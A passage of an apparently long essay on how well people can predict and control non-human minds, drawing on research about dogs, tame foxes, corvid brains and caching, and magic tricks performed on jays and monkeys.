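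Faunalytics also reports that people with more experience of dogs were less likely to notice Oliver's negative states, the opposite of what Wan and colleagues found. This may be because Wan's clips showed frightened dogs with signs that most experts could agree on, whereas Oliver was probably only mildly unhappy. The participants also differed, since many of Wan's experienced participants were professionals and Molinaro's were students.

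The viewer's mood seems to matter less. Molinaro and Wynne (2025), in *Paw-spective shift*, showed about 300 students pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures, then asked them to rate clips of three dogs against a black background. The pictures changed the students' moods but not their ratings. When the researchers repeated the experiment with pictures of dogs, students who had seen pleasant ones rated the dogs in the clips as slightly less happy than students who had seen unpleasant ones. The effect accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the researchers could not explain it. If people judged dogs by simulating them, a good mood might make the dogs seem happier, so these results are weak evidence that the students judged them some other way.

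### Breeding for tameness

Dog owners in Wan's survey failed to recognise about four in ten of the frightened dogs, yet most owners never suffer a serious injury from their dogs. Breeding has made some dogs harder to read. Siniscalchi and colleagues note that flat-faced dogs have less flexible expressions and that long fur can hide a dog's eyes, mouth or legs. Living with dogs is presumably safe partly because they seldom do much harm when people misread them.

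A Russian experiment that began in 1959 shows how breeding can produce such an animal. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev wanted to turn foxes into something like dogs by selecting only for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut tested them, and in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* she describes approaching each cage in thick gloves, opening the door, putting a stick inside and scoring the fox's reaction. Most of the early foxes attacked or cowered. She bred from the calmest. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* puts these at about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females in each generation. In the sixth generation, about 2 per cent of the foxes eagerly sought human contact, whining, wagging their tails and licking people. By 2017, after 58 generations, about 70 per cent did.

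To test whether upbringing was responsible, Trut moved embryos between tame females and females from a line her team had bred for aggression. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. One aggressive female's foster pups ran to the cage door to greet people, and she growled, picked them up by the neck and threw them back into the nest.

These foxes did not start out wild, although popular accounts often say they did. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the late nineteenth century. The island's foxes were already unusually friendly, and Belyaev favoured exceptionally calm ones when choosing his first animals. Lord and colleagues mainly dispute the further claim that selection for tameness also produced floppy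 ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, review that dispute and conclude that domesticated animals do tend to share certain traits, though not because of selection for tameness alone.

Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherit differences in social behaviour, which is the finding that matters most for control. But their criticism suggests that breeders need to start with animals that already tolerate people to some extent. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

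Tameness did not make the foxes fully predictable. In 1974, Trut moved into a small house with Pushinka, a tame fox from about the fifteenth generation. One evening, after they had lived together for more than three months, Pushinka heard footsteps, ran at a night guard and barked at him. Trut knew Pushinka about as well as anyone could, but she had never seen the fox behave aggressively towards a person and did not foresee this. She still had no trouble ending it, as Pushinka stopped when Trut spoke calmly to the guard.

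### Following a pointing finger

Control also depends on how well the animal reads people, as when the chimpanzee Georgia swallowed her mouthful of water. Researchers often test this by hiding food in one of two or more places and pointing to the right one. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* says that dogs seemed to do better than chimpanzees and other apes, although researchers still dispute how capable apes are. *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* goes further, saying that neither chimpanzees nor wolves can use human signals as flexibly as dogs.

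Wolves are the more useful comparison, because they resemble dogs physically and are just as distantly related to humans. They can learn a lot from experience with people alone. According to *The Indispensable Dog*, hand-raised wolves can also follow pointing, while dogs that don't live as pets are worse at it than pet dogs. But hand-raised wolves are harder to handle than dogs. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues, 2009) found that wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with their handler, and that wolf pups bit the handler more.

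*Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* reports a similar difference in a task that each animal did with a familiar person. Wolves and dogs succeeded equally often, but when the person led the way from one tray to the next, dogs followed in 70 per cent of trials and wolves in 42 per cent. A wolf can evidently understand and work with a person about as well as a dog can, but is less willing to let the person decide what to do. *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation* argues that dogs' cooperation with people grew out of cooperation among wolves. If so, breeding changed whom dogs would follow more than it gave them new social abilities.

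### Keeping dogs and keeping chimpanzees

Dogs injure far more people than chimpanzees do, because Americans keep tens of millions of dogs, most of them loose in the home. A widely quoted estimate from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is that dogs bite about 4.5 million Americans a year, and dogs kill a few dozen in a typical year. Americans keep too few pet chimpanzees to give a reliable injury rate, so the evidence on them comes mainly from individual attacks.

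The best-known attack by a pet chimpanzee took place in Stamford, Connecticut, in February 2009. Sandra Herold had raised a chimpanzee called Travis in her home from infancy. When he was about 14, he attacked her friend Charla Nash, whom he had known for years, and left her blind and without hands. Herold had far more experience with Travis than most owners have with a dog.

An adult chimpanzee is stronger than a person of the same weight and can grip as well as bite, so it can do terrible damage in a single outburst. This explains only part of keepers' caution, because a large mastiff weighs as much as a big chimpanzee, and people let mastiffs wander around the house. The wolves and foxes are better evidence, because strength can hardly explain why hand-raised wolves struggle more than dogs, or why one line of foxes greets people and another attacks them.

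If control comes from breeding and experience together, an animal that lacks either should be harder to manage. Hand-raised wolves and the chimpanzee Travis had the experience without the breeding, and dogs that do not live as pets have the breeding with less of the experience. All of them are harder to manage, as predicted, although Travis is only one animal. The evidence includes no chimpanzee from a line bred for tameness, and such an animal might be even easier to live with than a dog. The evidence therefore shows that close kinship is neither necessary nor sufficient for control, but it does not rule out that kinship would help.

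### Emotions that dogs and humans share

Dogs may still be a poor example of an unfamiliar mind. Amici and colleagues note that humans and other mammals share the physiological basis of their basic emotions, and both experience and breeding could depend on this. People need little practice to interpret a dog's voice. Wan and colleagues cite experiments in which owners and non-owners matched barks to situations about equally well, and people blind from birth did as well as sighted people. Breeding for tameness also seems to work on a stress system that foxes share with humans. *Being a Dog* reports that the tame foxes had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood than unselected ones. This kind of breeding might not work on a mind that has nothing like fear.

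But chimpanzees share these systems too, and they are still not safe to keep at home. Species that share an emotion may also not show it in the same way, since fear was the emotion beginners failed to see in dogs. And the systems that breeding depends on may not be unique to mammals. *Fear and Foxes* points out that people have bred birds as well as mammals to live alongside them, and that reduced fear is common in domesticated species.

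## Crows and ravens: similar abilities from a differently organised brain

Crows, ravens and jays (corvids) have less in common with us than dogs do. Their lineage split from the human one more than 300 million years ago, nobody has bred them for tameness, and few people know one well. Yet they can do many things that people once associated only with apes. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) mentions New Caledonian crows that make tools and Clark's nutcrackers that remember around 10,000 places where they have stored food. Corvids, parrots and great apes can all find an object that someone has moved while it was hidden under a cup. Corvids therefore make it easier than apes or dogs do to distinguish the effects of having similar abilities to ours from the effects of having a similar brain.

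### Where bird and mammal brains differ

In mammals, the pallium includes the cortex, a sheet of nerve cells arranged in layers. Birds have no such sheet, and their pallial cells sit in dense clusters. Someone judging by this layout alone would have expected crows to have limited cognitive abilities.

The difference is smaller at other scales. *NSF Workshop Report* cites work by Stacho and others showing that the sensory areas of the bird pallium have something like layers and columns, which suggests that they process information much as cortex does. At the largest scale, *Connectomes* describes a map of the nerve tracts that divide a pigeon's forebrain into modules. The main modules correspond in function to those of the human brain.

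Birds and mammals also process sensory information in circuits with the same three stages. One group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. A second group integrates these signals, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. Researchers have argued for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited this circuit from a common ancestor or evolved it separately.

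Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues traced how the circuits form in chicks, mice and geckos (*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*). They injected embryos at different ages with a substance that marks newly formed cells, and later checked where the marked neurons had ended up. In one of the chick's two circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, but in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse cortex integrate signals, while the last to form in that chick circuit take no part in sensory processing. The chick circuit also grows from a different region of the embryonic pallium, one that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and an area concerned with smell.

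Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits probably evolved separately and came to do similar jobs. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job although embryos build them in very different ways.

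Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but both fly with modified versions of the forelimbs they inherited from a common ancestor. Birds and mammals likewise inherited a pallium and, apparently, its inhibitory neurons, which use similar genes in both groups. Most of the excitatory neurons, which carry information through the circuit, have diverged. *Birds Separately Evolved Complex Brains* (2025) mentions a few exceptions, including neurons that resemble those of the mammalian hippocampus.

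The case for separate evolution is strong but not conclusive. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that a common ancestor may already have had the circuit, with only the way embryos build it changing since. They think this unlikely because they know of no other inherited brain circuit that develops so differently in different species.

A crow's brain differs from a human's in its overall layout, its embryonic development and most of its excitatory cells, but much less in how information flows through it. The matching process that simulation needs presumably depends more on this flow than on which neurons formed first. A crow may therefore be closer to a human in the respect that matters for prediction than its anatomy suggests.

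### Brain size and the transparent cylinder

One attempt to predict animals' abilities from their brains used a simple measurement, size. In 2014, MacLean and colleagues published results from 567 animals of 36 species. In one of their two tasks, an animal learned to take food from the middle of an opaque cylinder by reaching in at either end. The experimenters then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one. An animal failed the trial if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped into the wall, and passed if it went round to an opening. The great apes did best, and absolute brain volume predicted a species' success better than anything else the researchers measured, including brain size relative to body size.

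But 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. Each bird had ten trials, and only its first reach in each trial counted. The table compares these birds with some of the species that MacLean's team tested.

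| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Trials passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100 |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100 |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1 |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97 |
| Bonobo | 341.3 | 95 |
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92 |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80 |
| Grey wolf | 127.1 | 77.3 |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 76.7 |

Ravens did 20 percentage points better than macaques, whose brains are six times as large, and equalled chimpanzees. A prediction based on brain volume would have put ravens well below macaques. MacLean's own results had already given reason to doubt such predictions, since scrub jays did about as well as wolves, whose brains are more than forty times as large.

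Brain volume still predicted success among the ten bird species that the two teams tested between them. The rule may therefore work for animals whose brains are built alike but fail for a brain with a different design.

Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that the number of neurons might explain the results better than brain volume. Later the same year, Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in parrots and songbirds, which include corvids. According to *Bird brains*, they found about twice as many neurons as in primate brains of similar size, with a larger share in the forebrain. A survey reported in *Recent developments in parrot cognition* provides some evidence that these neurons matter, since bird species with more neurons in the pallium tended to be more innovative.

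Neuron counts make the ravens' success less surprising, but they do not fully reconcile it with the rule. A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large as a raven's, so even with neurons packed twice as densely, the raven would still have far fewer. Other animals also fit the rule poorly. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that domestic cats could do as well as apes and corvids. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports a strong performance by a small songbird. Parrots do worse than expected, although they have many neurons and are good at waiting for a larger reward. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* examines whether they lack this kind of control or whether the cylinder is a bad way to measure it.

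There are good reasons to doubt that the cylinder task is a sound measure of self-control. Cats passed less often when the cylinder was smaller, so scores depend partly on the apparatus. Four of the bird species in MacLean's study improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were learning about transparent surfaces. Kabadayi's birds had encountered such surfaces since they were young and did not improve. Some of the difference between species may therefore reflect experience, which also affected people's judgements of frightened dogs. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that the results offer little insight into how self-control evolved. Many psychologists reserve that term for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later, whereas the cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a movement.

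The results of MacLean's other task give more support to a link between self-control and kinship with humans. An animal repeatedly found food under one container, then watched the experimenter move the food to another, and had to search there to pass. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalyses the results and finds that only monkeys and apes did better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three containers. But each animal had only one trial, and Kabadayi and colleagues point out that New Caledonian crows do better at this task after training in following human hands. A bird may therefore fail because it does not watch the experimenter's hand closely, rather than because it cannot resist the old container.

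Brain volume is a very crude description of architecture, so its failure as a predictor does not show that detailed knowledge of a crow's circuits would be useless. But people had tested the rule mainly on primates, and nothing about it indicated that it would fail for ravens.

### The best height for dropping a whelk

On Mandarte Island in British Columbia, Northwestern crows eat whelks, a kind of sea snail. A crow picks one up on the shore, flies almost straight up, drops it on the rocks and dives after it, then tries again if the shell does not break. In the 1970s, the biologist Reto Zach asked whether the crows fly to the height that lets them break a shell with the least effort.

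A crow that flies higher before dropping a whelk uses more energy on each climb but needs fewer climbs. If a whelk dropped from *H* metres takes *N* drops to break, the crow climbs *H* × *N* metres in total. Zach measured *N* by dropping whelks himself from different heights. *Optimization* (Mahaffy, 2000) gives his results. The third column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Height of each drop (m) | Drops needed | Total climb (m) |
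|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56 | 84 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 30.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 30.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 31 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 37.5 |

To find the best height exactly, Mahaffy fits a curve to the data:

*N* = 1 + *a* / (*H* − *b*), with *a* = 15.97 and *b* = 1.209.

The 1 is there because breaking a whelk takes at least one drop, and *b* is the height at which, according to the curve, a whelk will never break. The total climb is *H* times this expression. Calculus shows that it is smallest when *H* = *b* + √(*ab*), which is 1.209 + 4.394, or about 5.6 metres. *Selection and Dropping of Whelks By Northwestern Crows* reports that the crows dropped whelks from an average height of 5.23 metres.

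The match is less impressive than it looks, because a crow choosing any height between 3 and 10 metres would climb only about 3 per cent more in total than the minimum. The figure of 5.6 metres therefore depends heavily on the curve Mahaffy chose. Zach's measurements do clearly predict that crows should avoid drops of 2 metres or less and have no reason to fly as high as 15.

The calculation also leaves out the effort of going down to pick up the whelk after each failed drop, so *Shell dropping by Northwestern Crows* argues that height climbed is probably the wrong measure of effort. If this handling takes as much effort as climbing *c* metres, the best height on Mahaffy's curve becomes *b* + √(*a*(*b* + *c*)). Even when *c* is only 1 metre, the best height rises from 5.6 to 7.1 metres, because each drop takes more effort and dropping from higher up means fewer drops. The article finds that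 real crows fly lower than any of the models it examines predicts, and concludes that nobody should cite the crows as a success for optimal foraging theory, which assumes that animals get food as efficiently as possible.

That is a fair objection to claims of precision, but an observer may not need much precision. With the extra metre included, Zach's data imply that a crow dropping whelks from 5 metres does only about 6 per cent more work than it would at the best height. Someone who had never seen these crows and knew nothing about their brains could have dropped whelks from a tall pole and correctly predicted that the crows would fly up several metres.

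Function predicts the crows' choice of whelks even better. Large whelks contain more meat, and Zach found that they also break more easily, so a crow should prefer them. Crows took the largest whelks they could find and ignored smaller ones that were just as good to eat. They judged size first by sight and then by weight, sometimes picking up a whelk and putting it down again.

When a prediction of this kind fails, the usual reason may be that the animal has another aim the observer left out. Crows often lost some height before dropping a whelk, presumably to watch where it bounced. Crows drop walnuts from lower heights when many other crows are close enough to steal them. An observer can add such aims to the calculation, but has to learn about them by studying how the animals live, as Burke's group did with honeyeaters.

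### Similar errors from different brains

Experiments on number show that crows and humans can also make similar mistakes. Andreas Nieder, a neurobiologist at the University of Tübingen, and his colleagues have trained monkeys and crows to look at a group of dots, remember how many there were and recognise another group with the same number. Both animals make more mistakes when two numbers are close together and, for a given difference, when the numbers are large. People show the same pattern when they judge the number of dots without counting.

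*Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes neurons in humans, monkeys and crows that each respond most strongly to one particular number. A neuron that prefers four also responds to three and five, but less strongly. Neurons that prefer larger numbers respond to a wider range on either side, so their signals are easier to confuse. In monkeys, these neurons are in the frontal and parietal cortex. In crows, they are in the nidopallium caudolaterale, which *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* describes as a possible equivalent of the primate prefrontal cortex. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, found that pigeons also represent number in a visual area of the pallium. In 2019, Nieder and two colleagues reported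 units with similar tuning in an artificial network trained only to recognise objects in pictures.

These results weaken the argument that people can foresee an animal's mistakes only if its brain is similar to theirs. People who know that they might mistake nine dots for eight, but not two for one, could expect a crow to make the same kind of mistake, and they would be right even though the crow has no layered cortex. But Nieder did not ask anyone to predict a crow's answers, and judging numbers is a narrow task. Experiments in which people perform magic tricks for jays test more directly whether birds make the mistakes that people would expect.

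Researchers can also foresee some of a crow's mistakes by recording from its brain. Kirschhock and Nieder (2022), in *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow translate perceived numerosity*, trained crows to peck the number of times shown on a display. While a crow was preparing to peck, the activity of its neurons predicted whether it would mistakenly plan too few or too many pecks. An observer without the recordings would presumably have had to wait until the crow stopped pecking to detect the mistake. As with the rat recordings, this method requires electrodes and a trained animal, but the animal's brain doesn't have to be like ours.

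### How far the comparison with apes goes

The title of one article states that *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, and there is a good deal of evidence for similar claims about other corvids. But much of this evidence comes from studies of only a few birds. Kabadayi and colleagues tested only five ravens. If a third of all ravens sometimes failed the cylinder task, a random sample of five would have a 13 per cent chance of including none of those birds. Studies of how young corvids learn to find hidden objects have used as few as five carrion crows or five Eurasian jays. The research is also concentrated in a few places. Miller and colleagues reviewed 47 articles on the development of corvid cognition and found that 21 reported research done in Austria.

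Ravens and chimpanzees both passed every trial with the cylinder, so the task was too easy to show whether one species has better control than the other. The scores of the other two corvids don't show what the birds were doing when they failed. Kabadayi and colleagues noticed that some nudged the cylinder or seemed to be examining how it was attached, rather than reaching for the food as if the wall were not there. An observer who knows only that jackdaws and bonobos have similar scores cannot infer that they will do similar things next.

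Researchers disagree most about whether corvids understand other minds, and the main evidence comes from the way they hide food. Scrub jays bury spare food and return for it later, but other jays may steal it if they saw where it was buried. In an experiment by Emery and Clayton, seven jays hid worms either in front of another jay or in private. Several hours later, the jays recovered their worms in private, and they moved a larger share to new places if another jay had seen them hide the food.

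A person in the jay's position would move the food because the other bird knew where it was. *After 150 years of watching* describes a simpler explanation from Penn and Povinelli, who think the jays have learned to move their food if another bird watched them hide it. *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) showed that the jays may not even need to remember whether another bird was watching.

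One computer model simulates a jay that remembers where it has hidden and recovered food, but not who was present. An onlooker causes the jay stress, and stress makes it cache more, which includes moving food it has already hidden. It later remembers many hiding places that are now empty, and each time it searches one and finds nothing, it becomes more stressed and moves more food. As real jays had done, the simulated birds moved more food after caching in front of an onlooker, and more still if the onlooker was dominant. They also moved a larger share of the food hidden close to the onlooker than of food hidden farther away.

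Van der Vaart and colleagues adjusted three settings until the model matched the real jays, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. But the model does show that this behaviour can arise without an understanding of other minds. Van der Vaart and colleagues also proposed ways to test the model. If stress is the cause, for example, jays should move more of their food after an experimenter secretly removes some of it, even if no other bird has been watching.

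All of these explanations predict that a jay will move its food after another jay has watched it hide the food, so we can predict what jays will do in a familiar situation without choosing between the explanations. But in an unfamiliar situation, a bird that understands what others can see may act differently from one that has learned a rule about visible onlookers.

### Ravens and the peephole

Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, created such a situation for ravens. In earlier experiments, the bird could always see a competitor at some stage, so it might have been reacting to the direction of the competitor's head or eyes. Bugnyar and colleagues tested whether ravens would guard their food from a competitor they could hear but not see.

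The experimenters used two rooms separated by a wooden wall with two windows. Each window had a cover with a peephole that they could open or close. They first gave each raven food to hide in one room while other ravens were in the next. When the windows were open rather than closed, the raven hid its food faster and returned less often to improve the hiding place. Both changes make sense as precautions, because ravens readily notice a place that they have seen another raven touch.

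Next, the ravens learned to look through a peephole to watch a person hide cheese in the other room, and then went in to find it. During this training, they never saw another raven use the hole and had no chance to hide food while it was open. In the test, the experimenters covered the windows, opened one peephole and played raven recordings from the other room, which was empty.

Nine ravens completed the test. They hid their food faster than they had with the windows and peepholes closed (p = 0.012), and returned less often to improve the hiding place (p = 0.024). Bugnyar and colleagues concluded that the ravens had used their own experience of the peephole to work out that another bird could see through it. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* discusses this as a possible form of simulation and traces the experiment's design to a proposal by Heyes for chimpanzees. She suggested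 letting chimpanzees try on transparent and opaque goggles, then testing whether they treated other chimpanzees differently according to which pair the others were wearing.

The result is hard to explain by stress, because the model bird hides more food and moves it more often when another bird is watching, whereas the ravens returned to their caches less. But van der Vaart and colleagues designed their model for scrub jays, which often cache more in company, and acknowledged that other corvids tend to do the opposite. Their explanation may still be right for scrub jays.

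The ravens' understanding also had limits. Bugnyar and colleagues found no significant difference between the ravens' behaviour with an open peephole and with open windows. But the difference in how long the ravens took to hide food was close to significant (p = 0.08), and a test of nine birds could easily miss a real difference. The ravens did not reliably hide food where it was out of view from the open peephole. On average they hid 2.78 items out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could be due to chance. Bugnyar and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many human adults would work out the right places, so this failure does not show that ravens are less capable than people.

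This ability makes ravens harder to observe. They may wait until a competitor has left before hiding food, hide it behind obstacles, or stay away from it while another raven is around. Someone who watched ravens only in company would misjudge how they behave in private, where they take longer to hide food and return to it more often. The observer would also have to avoid giving the birds subtle clues, since an open hole and a few sounds were enough to change their behaviour.

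The peephole experiment tested how ravens respond to other ravens, but some corvids also pay close attention to people. Miller and colleagues report that jackdaws recognise individual humans and learn from others whom to avoid. Apes can conceal things from people, as the chimpanzee Georgia did when she hid her mouthful of water from visitors. Animals with very different brains can evidently learn to take an observer into account, so an overseer could not avoid this problem by choosing a mind with a less human-like architecture.

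Knowing what the behaviour is for helps an observer predict it only up to a point. Someone who knows that ravens steal from one another can predict that they will try to keep their food secret, but still will not know where a particular raven has hidden it. The better the raven judges what others can see, the less an observer will learn by watching.

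## Jays, monkeys and sleight of hand: whose mistakes people can foresee

Magic tricks are better than the cylinder task for comparing mistakes, because a magician designs a trick to produce a mistake and knows in advance which one most people will make. If minds like ours are easier to predict because they make the same mistakes we do, tricks that fool people should also fool our close relatives and fool birds less often.

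Elias Garcia-Pelegrin, a psychologist who had worked as a cruise ship magician, tried sleight of hand on Eurasian jays at the University of Cambridge. Jays deceive one another in similar ways. Scientific American's *How Magic Tricks Help Us Understand Animal Minds* describes jays that move their food half a dozen times in front of an onlooker, sometimes pretending to bury it while keeping it in a throat pouch.

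### Three tricks and what they exploit

In all three of Garcia-Pelegrin's tricks, the observer has to choose which of two closed hands holds a small object. In palming, the magician grips the object in the middle of one palm and pretends to pass it to the other hand. In the French drop, he holds the object up between the thumb and fingers of one hand and reaches over with the other as if to take it. The reaching fingers hide the object while he lets it fall into the palm of the first hand. Both tricks work because people know what passing an object looks like and, when they cannot see part of the movement, assume it ended in the usual way.

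In the fast pass, the magician actually throws the object from one hand to the other, but so quickly that people miss it. Human eyes move in jumps, and people see nothing for a split second during each jump. Garcia-Pelegrin explains in The Conversation's *We performed magic tricks on birds* that this trick does not depend on expectations about hands.

### Why the jays chose as they did

Garcia-Pelegrin, Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the perceptual inabilities of Eurasian jays*, performed the tricks with a worm for six jays. Each bird pecked at the hand it thought held the worm, and ate the worm if it was right. Eighty people watched videos of the tricks and also chose a hand. Random guesses would be right half the time. According to Luntz (2021), in *Can You Beat A Bird At Spotting A Magic Trick?*, people chose correctly between 13 and 27 per cent of the time, depending on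 the trick. The jays were right 70 per cent of the time with the French drop and 60 per cent with palming, but only 26 per cent with the fast pass.

Someone who predicted that the jays would fall for every trick, as people do, would have been right in 30, 40 or 74 per cent of trials, depending on the trick. If the birds saw each trick equally often, the average is 48 per cent, which is no better than chance.

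A simple rule would have predicted the jays' choices better. The researchers also moved the worm slowly in some trials, and ScienceAlert reports that the jays seemed to assume the worm had stayed where it was unless they saw it move. A bird following this rule will get palming and the French drop right, because the worm never changes hands, and the fast pass wrong, because the worm changes hands unseen. Predictions based on the rule would have been right about 68 per cent of the time, though this is a generous test because the rule comes from the same experiment. Even so, the result suggests that the jays did not see through the tricks as a sceptical person might. When Garcia-Pelegrin made ordinary hand movements for comparison, people were almost always right, but the jays still made many mistakes.

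The fast pass fooled jays, although Garcia-Pelegrin, an expert, told Scientific American that he would have expected them never to fall for it. He reasoned that birds can see much faster movements than people can and depend less on eye jumps. A recording of a jay called Homer suggests why the pass worked. Homer watched the worm with one eye, turned to face forward as the hands began to move, and then chose the hand where the worm had started. Garcia-Pelegrin thinks that jays may briefly see nothing when they switch from one eye to both.

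If he is right, jays and people make the same mistake for different reasons, and anyone who predicted it by imagining themselves in the jay's place was right only by luck. A jay that watched with both eyes from the start should notice the throw, while a person would still miss it. His doctoral thesis, *The Comparative Science of Magic*, reports that fast movements fooled every species he tested, despite large differences in their vision. It leaves open whether these species inherited the weakness from a common ancestor or evolved it separately.

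Six birds are too few to give precise percentages. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the jays watched a live performance for food and the people watched videos for no reward. The videos ran at 30 frames a second, which may have made a very fast throw harder to see than it would have been live.

### A pretended drop that does fool jays

Jays have some expectations about what human hands will do. Schnell, Loconsole and colleagues (2021), in *Jays are sensitive to cognitive illusions*, adapted the trick in which balls appear and disappear under cups. The experimenter seemed to drop a jay's favourite food into one of two cups, but kept it hidden between the fingers. The cup already contained a food the bird liked less. When the jay lifted the cup, it was more likely to check that cup again and look under the other one than in trials without the trick, and it often refused the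 less-liked food.

To check that the pretended drop was convincing, the researchers sometimes used it when the cup already held the food the jay had just seen. The jays then behaved as they did after a real drop. The six birds in this experiment also included Homer and Stuka, a jay that Scientific American describes choosing correctly after a French drop. Perhaps the pretended drop fooled them because jays put food into hiding places themselves but don't pass it from hand to hand.

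Foreseeing that an animal will make a mistake is also different from foreseeing how it will react when it discovers the mistake. Schnell and colleagues cite an experiment in which apes and dogs looked and sniffed for longer when the food had changed, but never refused it. Among the jays, dominant birds were the most likely to refuse.

### Monkeys with different thumbs

Nicola Clayton, who heads the Cambridge laboratory, suspected that the French drop failed on the jays because they have no hands. The birds were raised by people, so they had often seen someone pick up food with finger and thumb, but they could not do it themselves.

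Garcia-Pelegrin, Miller and colleagues, in *Manual action expectation and biomechanical ability* (2023), tested her idea on eight capuchins, eight squirrel monkeys and eight marmosets. All three are New World monkeys, so they are equally distant relatives of humans, but their thumbs differ. A capuchin can pinch food between its thumb and a fingertip (a precision grip). A squirrel monkey can only press its thumb against the side of a finger. A marmoset's thumb lines up with its fingers and cannot close against them.

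The French drop fooled the capuchins 81 per cent of the time, the squirrel monkeys 93 per cent and the marmosets 6 per cent, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sleight of hand magic trick only fools monkeys with opposable thumbs*. When Garcia-Pelegrin made the same movement but actually took the food, capuchins and squirrel monkeys mostly chose correctly. Marmosets mostly chose the wrong hand, though this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They apparently chose the hand that had held the food at the start, much as the jays did.

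The researchers then invented a version in which the magician pretends to grab the food with his whole fist, a movement that all three species can make. It fooled all three, and it fooled the marmosets 94 per cent of the time. The marmosets were therefore not simply better at spotting deception, nor were they indifferent to what human hands do.

The three species are equally related to humans, so kinship with us cannot explain these differences. The animals' own manual abilities explain them much better. Capuchins evolved their precision grip independently of humans. The monkeys' brains may also matter, because hands and brains evolve together. A region of the cortex that helps primates make and interpret hand movements is up to 16 times as large in capuchins as in marmosets.

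Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues explain the results with common coding, the theory that watching an action activates the same representations as performing it. This resembles simulation, in that the monkey predicts the magician by drawing on its own ability to grip. *Own experience affects capuchin monkeys looking at another's action* (Kuroshima, Kaiser and Fragaszy, 2014) provides some support. The capuchins in that study looked equally long at two unfamiliar ways of opening a container, but after practising one, they looked longer when a person used it.

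The squirrel monkeys are a problem for the theory. The French drop fooled them, but the researchers had predicted that it would not, since these monkeys cannot make a precision grip. The researchers now suggest that being able to make a rough version of the movement is enough. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and each species made only 16 choices per trick. They think it unlikely that the squirrel monkeys were fooled because they had seen more of human hands than the marmosets had. Staff regularly handled the marmosets and fed them by hand, whereas the other monkeys lived in zoos where keepers usually scatter the food.

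### How practice changes people's mistakes

People with the same kind of body and brain do not all fall for the same tricks. For *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects* (2022), Garcia-Pelegrin, Wilkins and Clayton showed 93 magicians videos of palming and the French drop. They compared the magicians' answers with those of 165 non-magicians, collected for the jay project. Both tricks fooled the non-magicians and the magicians with less than five years' experience. More experienced magicians usually chose the correct hand.

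Experience also led to a new mistake. When the magician in the video made the French drop movement but really took the coin, non-magicians and newer magicians mostly chose correctly, but experienced magicians did no better than chance. The fingers hide the coin whether or not it is taken, and Garcia-Pelegrin and his co-authors think that people who have spent years deceiving others come to suspect a trick whenever a movement is ambiguous. In palming, a real transfer leaves the coin visible for a moment, and experienced magicians recognised these transfers as well as everyone else did.

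The five-year threshold is rough, because the survey recorded experience only in broad bands. The experienced magicians were also nearly all men, and everyone watched the same performer. Even so, a novice who used their own mind to predict a veteran's responses would have been wrong about both the French drop and the real transfer.

Magicians can predict an audience's mistake without knowing what causes it. Many magicians believe that the French drop depends on where the performer looks and how the hands move. Experiments in *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic* found that neither affected whether the trick worked. Magicians' success with it may come more from generations of watching audiences than from insight into how people think.

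### Circles that look larger than they are

Geometric illusions can be compared across more species than sleight of hand, because an animal can see them without having hands or knowing anything about them. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, most people think a circle surrounded by small circles is bigger than an identical circle surrounded by large ones. Researchers usually train an animal to choose the larger of two circles and then show it the illusion.

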